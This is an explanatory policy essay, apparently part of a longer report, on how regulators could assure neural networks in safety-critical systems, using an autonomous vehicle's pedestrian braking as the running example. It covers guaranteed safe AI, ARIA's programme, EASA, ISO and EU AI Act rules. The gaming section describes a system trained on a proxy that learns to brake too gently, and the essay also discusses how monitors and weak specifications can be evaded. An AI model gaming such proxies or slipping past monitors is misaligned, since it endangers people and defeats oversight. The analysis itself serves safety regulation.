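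Developers can also exploit statistical tests by repeating them. Suppose a detector passes if it misses no pedestrians in 59 scenes, a test meant to rule out a miss rate above 5%. A detector that misses 6% of pedestrians has a 2.6% chance of passing. But if a developer tries 100 such versions, each on a fresh set of scenes, there is a 93% chance that at least one passes. The assessor therefore has to control the test scenes and count every attempt.

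### A risk target for the whole system

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should have to prove their systems safe once risk or capability passes some threshold. Society would set the safety target, such as a maximum number of accidents of a given severity per year. The paper cites bridge building as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

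A risk target leaves the developer free to choose the design. The assessor inspects the safety case, which must list every assumption behind the claimed figure so that regulators and the public can challenge them. Many of the ways to cheat involve those assumptions. For example, if the target were a joint miss rate below 1%, a developer who assumed that the sensors' misses were independent would report 0.5% and pass, even though the vehicle misses 1.85% of pedestrians when the effect of fog is included.

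The average failure rate also depends on the choice of roads. Suppose a vehicle fails once per 100,000 miles in cities and never on motorways. If it drove nine motorway miles for every city mile, its average would fall to one failure per million miles, but its failure rate in cities would stay the same.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that a million miles without an intervention shows the failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is too generous, since 95% confidence would take about three million such miles. They also warn that the result may not last, because other drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles after getting used to them.

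### A mandatory checker or monitor

Under the last kind of rule, the network can remain unverified as long as a trustworthy checker tests its output before it reaches the brakes. The assessor would inspect the checker's specification, its code and any proof about it, and would also look at whether the checker has its own sensor and what the vehicle does after a failed check.

The specification is the easiest part to weaken. A flawless checker could enforce the rule "brake for any obstacle less than one metre ahead", but this would not prevent a collision at 50 km/h, when a vehicle needs 12 metres to stop. A carelessly written law might also accept a monitor with no sensor of its own.

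Dalrymple and colleagues add that a monitor should check whether the assumptions behind a proof still hold, for example that the road is dry, and that a trustworthy backup should take over if any of them fails. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down safely.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues' guaranteed safe AI framework combines a risk target with a mandatory verifier. It has three parts, which are a world model, a safety specification that defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model. This evidence can be a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as computation increases.

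The world model lets the specification cover outcomes. Without one, a verifier can prove only that certain inputs lead to certain outputs, for instance that a camera report leads to a brake command. To prove that the vehicle stops before it reaches the pedestrian, the verifier needs a description of tyres, roads and people.

The paper grades each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked, with six levels for world models. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrative.

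| Level | World model | In the braking example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | One network from camera to brakes |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network that predicts the next camera image |
| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models, tested against models people have proposed | A learned model that must give enough weight to textbook physics |
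| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | A Bayesian network after expert review |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | A stopping distance derived from the physics of friction |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | "If both sensors report a pedestrian, send a brake command" |

Levels 0 and 5 both lack a world model, Level 0 because nobody has written the assumptions down and Level 5 because its guarantee doesn't need any assumptions about the world. Without such assumptions, a Level 5 guarantee usually establishes less. Even if the rule in the table holds in every world, a collision can still happen, because both sensors may miss the pedestrian.

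Specifications have eight levels:

| Level | Specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A group of people judges whether the system is safe |
| 2 | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few manageable properties |
| 4 | Logical rules, some of whose terms are neural networks |
| 5 | Formal rules that AI assembles from parts people have audited |
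| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for safety in a comprehensive sense |
| 7 | A complete account of everything people might want in any situation |

The verifier has eleven levels, some of which the next table groups together.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Tests that are improvised, standardised or randomly varied |
| 4–5 | An automated search for failures, without or with access to the network's internal states |
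| 6–7 | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 8 | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues want Level 8 or above for strong guarantees. They consider Level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because people need to understand only the program that checks the proof, which can be a few hundred lines long. A test with no failures on 59 road scenes would probably count as Level 2 or 3, since it gives little evidence about roads unlike those in the test.

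### Unreadable networks and neural predicates

The framework does not require the AI to be readable, because the guarantee holds as long as the verifier and the world model can show that the system, or each of its outputs, meets the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues do want the world model to be understandable, because people have to trust it. They argue that this may be much easier than making the AI's behaviour understandable, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for winning. The chess comparison is less encouraging for driving, because a model of a street has to include the people in it.

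To account for human behaviour, the paper suggests listing the possible behaviours instead of predicting one, and requiring the verifier to prove safety for all of them. Suppose the model allows a pedestrian standing 1.5 metres from the vehicle's path to run at 3 metres per second in any direction, and so to reach the path in half a second. At 50 km/h the vehicle covers about 7 metres in that time but needs 12 metres to stop, so a pedestrian who sets off when the vehicle is 10 metres away may be hit. Ignoring reaction time and the vehicle's length, the guarantee would hold only at speeds up to about 29 km/h. The model is easy to read and probably correct, but the vehicle would have to slow down for almost everyone standing at a kerb.

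Level 4 specifications admit neural networks into the rules themselves. A rule for the vehicle might be

if Pedestrian(image) is true, send a brake command within 0.2 seconds

where Pedestrian is a neural network that gives the word its meaning. This avoids the need for a formula that defines a pedestrian, but a proof then shows only that the vehicle brakes whenever the network outputs "true". An assessor who accepted a Level 4 specification with a Level 9 proof would therefore still need a statistical test of the neural term, and the weaker result would limit the claim about real pedestrians.

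Dalrymple and colleagues also describe how to avoid the neural term by writing the specification for the whole vehicle. "Do not hit anyone" can refer to the positions of bodies in the world model, without mentioning pixels. But the proof still has to connect those bodies to the camera's output, so the difficulty moves from the specification to the world model, which must now describe how people appear to the detector.

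A developer can mix levels within one system. The model of braking physics might reach Level 4 while the model of pedestrians remains at Level 2. A law that required "Level 3 or above" without specifying which parts must meet it would therefore be easy to evade.

### What happened to ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's research agency ARIA set out to demonstrate systems of this kind in a £59 million programme that began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and ends in late 2027. The plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. This would build support for requiring powerful AI to operate behind a gatekeeper, a checker that releases an output only when there is evidence that it is safe.

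In November 2025 ARIA dropped the machine-learning track, which would have paid a team to develop AI for this workflow. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive without special funding. He had also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected. The £18 million set aside for the track went into tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

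ARIA then cancelled a planned call for projects that would control physical systems, and made cybersecurity the main application. The programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, says that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. If such AI is openly available, a gatekeeper rule cannot restrain everyone, because someone with a copy of the model can run it without the gatekeeper.

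Nora Ammann's revised *Safeguarded AI* programme thesis of May 2026 says that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely". Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, now aims to strengthen society's defences, starting with software that AI agents write and prove correct. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the lack of political agreement, so it is not evidence that gatekeepers fail technically. But the change makes a large demonstration in vehicles or power grids less likely, and regulators would have learned a lot from one.

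Two points in the new thesis apply to any rule about verification. As AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to examine those most carefully. Assessors also need good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in front of them. Otherwise, a manufacturer could verify one detector and install a different one. A rule could require a digital fingerprint of the verified weights, which the vehicle would compare with the fingerprint of its installed weights each time it starts.

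### What existing rules require

The main European and international documents prescribe evidence and risk management. None of them appears to set a numerical limit on the neural share.

| Document | Subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposed specifications, NPA 2025-07 | Trustworthy AI in aviation | Published in November 2025, not yet adopted at last report |
| EASA's concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Technical guidance on AI in aviation | Published for comment in June 2026 |
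| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety functions of any industry | Technical report from 2024, without binding requirements |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Voluntary specification from 2024 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13–15 | High-risk AI systems | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |

In aviation, EASA wants the effort spent on assurance to match both the safety risk and how heavily people rely on the AI. It grades systems from Level 0, where AI only processes information in the background, to Level 3, where it may act with little or no human intervention in real time. It suggests that assessors ask about the conditions in which the system should operate, how developers chose and labelled the data, whether tests include abnormal situations, and how operators will detect declining performance. An assessor who asked these questions about the camera detector would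 learn whether its test set lacked images of fog or children.

The rules are not yet final. The public comment period on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular parts of aviation.

The concept paper EASA (2026) released in June extends the guidance to symbolic AI, so a readable model still needs assurance under this approach. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post on the paper's opening chapters, explains that a reasoning engine draws conclusions nobody wrote down, and that developers must show its knowledge base is correct and complete. It also reports that EASA does not expect anyone to verify every behaviour of a learning or reasoning system, and aims to keep the remaining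 uncertainty within known limits.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 comes closest to sorting systems by how neural they are, but its three classes depend on what engineers can show about the technology. Class I is AI technology for which existing safety standards are sufficient. Class II needs additional methods to make up for what those standards cannot establish, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. The report combines these classes with levels of use, which range from AI that makes safety decisions itself to AI with no influence on safety. The fixed tables of the braking network might fall into Class I, while a neural detector would be in Class II at best.

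ISO/PAS 8800 is the most relevant document for the braking vehicle. It supplements two standards for cars, one on faults in electronics and one on hazards that arise even when everything works as designed, such as when a detector does not recognise a person in unusual clothing. The manufacturer derives safety requirements for the AI from those of the vehicle, then argues that the AI meets them, using evidence about data, design, testing and use on the road. The manufacturer also has to justify how strong this evidence needs to be, which means the assessment depends heavily on the assessor's judgement.

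The EU AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, and a neural network can meet them. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output. Article 14 requires effective human oversight, including the ability to override or stop the system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. Because the transparency requirement concerns the use of the output, good instructions and honestly reported accuracy figures may help more with compliance than a readable model.

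An amendment published in July 2026 postponed these obligations. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. But the Act mostly applies to cars and aircraft indirectly, by obliging EU institutions to take its requirements into account when they write vehicle and aviation rules. EASA's proposed specifications result from this obligation.

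Much will also depend on how technical standards define "appropriate". European standards bodies are still writing them, and in November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman called for more openness about the process (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). If the standards accept a single average accuracy figure, a detector could comply while missing most pedestrians in fog.

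US measures have focused on testing and disclosure for the most capable general models. A bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025 would make developers take part in a federal testing programme before releasing such models. A California law signed the same month, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither limits how much of a system may be neural or requires a formal proof.

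### Cost

Formal guarantees are expensive even for simple software, because they require highly specialised labour. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do much of this work. They also point out that developers can reuse specifications and verification tools for later systems, whereas thorough testing costs roughly the same for each new model.

This reply is convincing for the parts that stay the same, such as the rule about stopping distance, which engineers can write once and use for years. But the manufacturer has to repeat the detector's proofs and road tests after every retraining. Focusing the requirement on a small, stable checker would therefore cost less over time than requiring new evidence about the network after each update.

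### Lost capability

A strict rule may force developers to use less capable systems or to run good ones too cautiously. The vehicle that slows to 29 km/h beside every pedestrian is safe but may be so slow that people choose to drive themselves. If they drive less safely than the vehicle would have at normal speed, the rule leads to more deaths. The blog post on EASA's paper describes one response, which is to reduce the required assurance by one level, within firm limits, for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall.

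A monitor reduces performance less than a cap does, because it leaves the network in place and intervenes only when a check fails. The size of the reduction depends on how often the monitor raises false alarms. Regulators could require developers to report needless interventions as well as missed dangers, so that developers can't get a perfect safety record by making a vehicle that hardly moves.

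### Gaming

Each kind of requirement uses a measurable proxy for safety, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such proxies can fail once a system or its developer optimises for them. For example, infrequent hard braking might normally indicate careful driving, but a system trained to meet a limit on hard braking could learn to brake too gently when someone steps into the road.

The paper recommends specifications that a system can satisfy completely. Once the collision risk is below the limit, the system gains nothing by lowering the measured risk further, which reduces the pressure to exploit flaws in the measure. AI can also help by finding situations in which two proposed specifications conflict, so that people can decide which one they meant. These remedies reduce accidental gaming by the AI but do less against a manufacturer that prefers the weaker specification, so someone other than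 the manufacturer should have to approve the specification.

### A world too complicated to model

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can model the world accurately enough for its proofs to be very useful. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount. This works only for sources of uncertainty that someone has thought to include, so if a model has no variable for fog, the guarantee will not account for uncertainty about fog.

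They also argue that an accurate model of the world must be possible, because an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans would itself need one. That may be true, but the AI's model could be as unreadable as the rest of it, and the framework needs a model that people can audit. Their best reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world. Testing the vehicle only on dry roads, for instance, assumes that wet roads do not matter much, and an assessor could at least see that assumption in a written model.

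### General-purpose models

A cap on the neural share of a system would ban today's general-purpose language models, since one neural network produces almost all of their behaviour. Other requirements are hard to apply because there is no specification to verify the network against. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harmful advice is hard to define, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and the situation.

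One option is to regulate how a model is used instead of the model itself. When a language model translates a program into another programming language, a verifier can check that the two versions behave identically, so the model itself does not need to be verified for that job. The paper also suggests DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, whatever instructions an AI sends them. These guarantees cover only the translated program and the synthesiser, which is a physical bottleneck.

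Open conversation has no such bottleneck. A developer could have another neural network judge each answer before the user sees it, as LawZero proposes to do with its Predictor, but a black box that interprets rules written in ordinary language reaches only Level 2 on the specification scale. A regulator can currently require tests, monitoring and reports of harm for a chatbot that gives medical or legal advice, but not a proof that the advice is safe.
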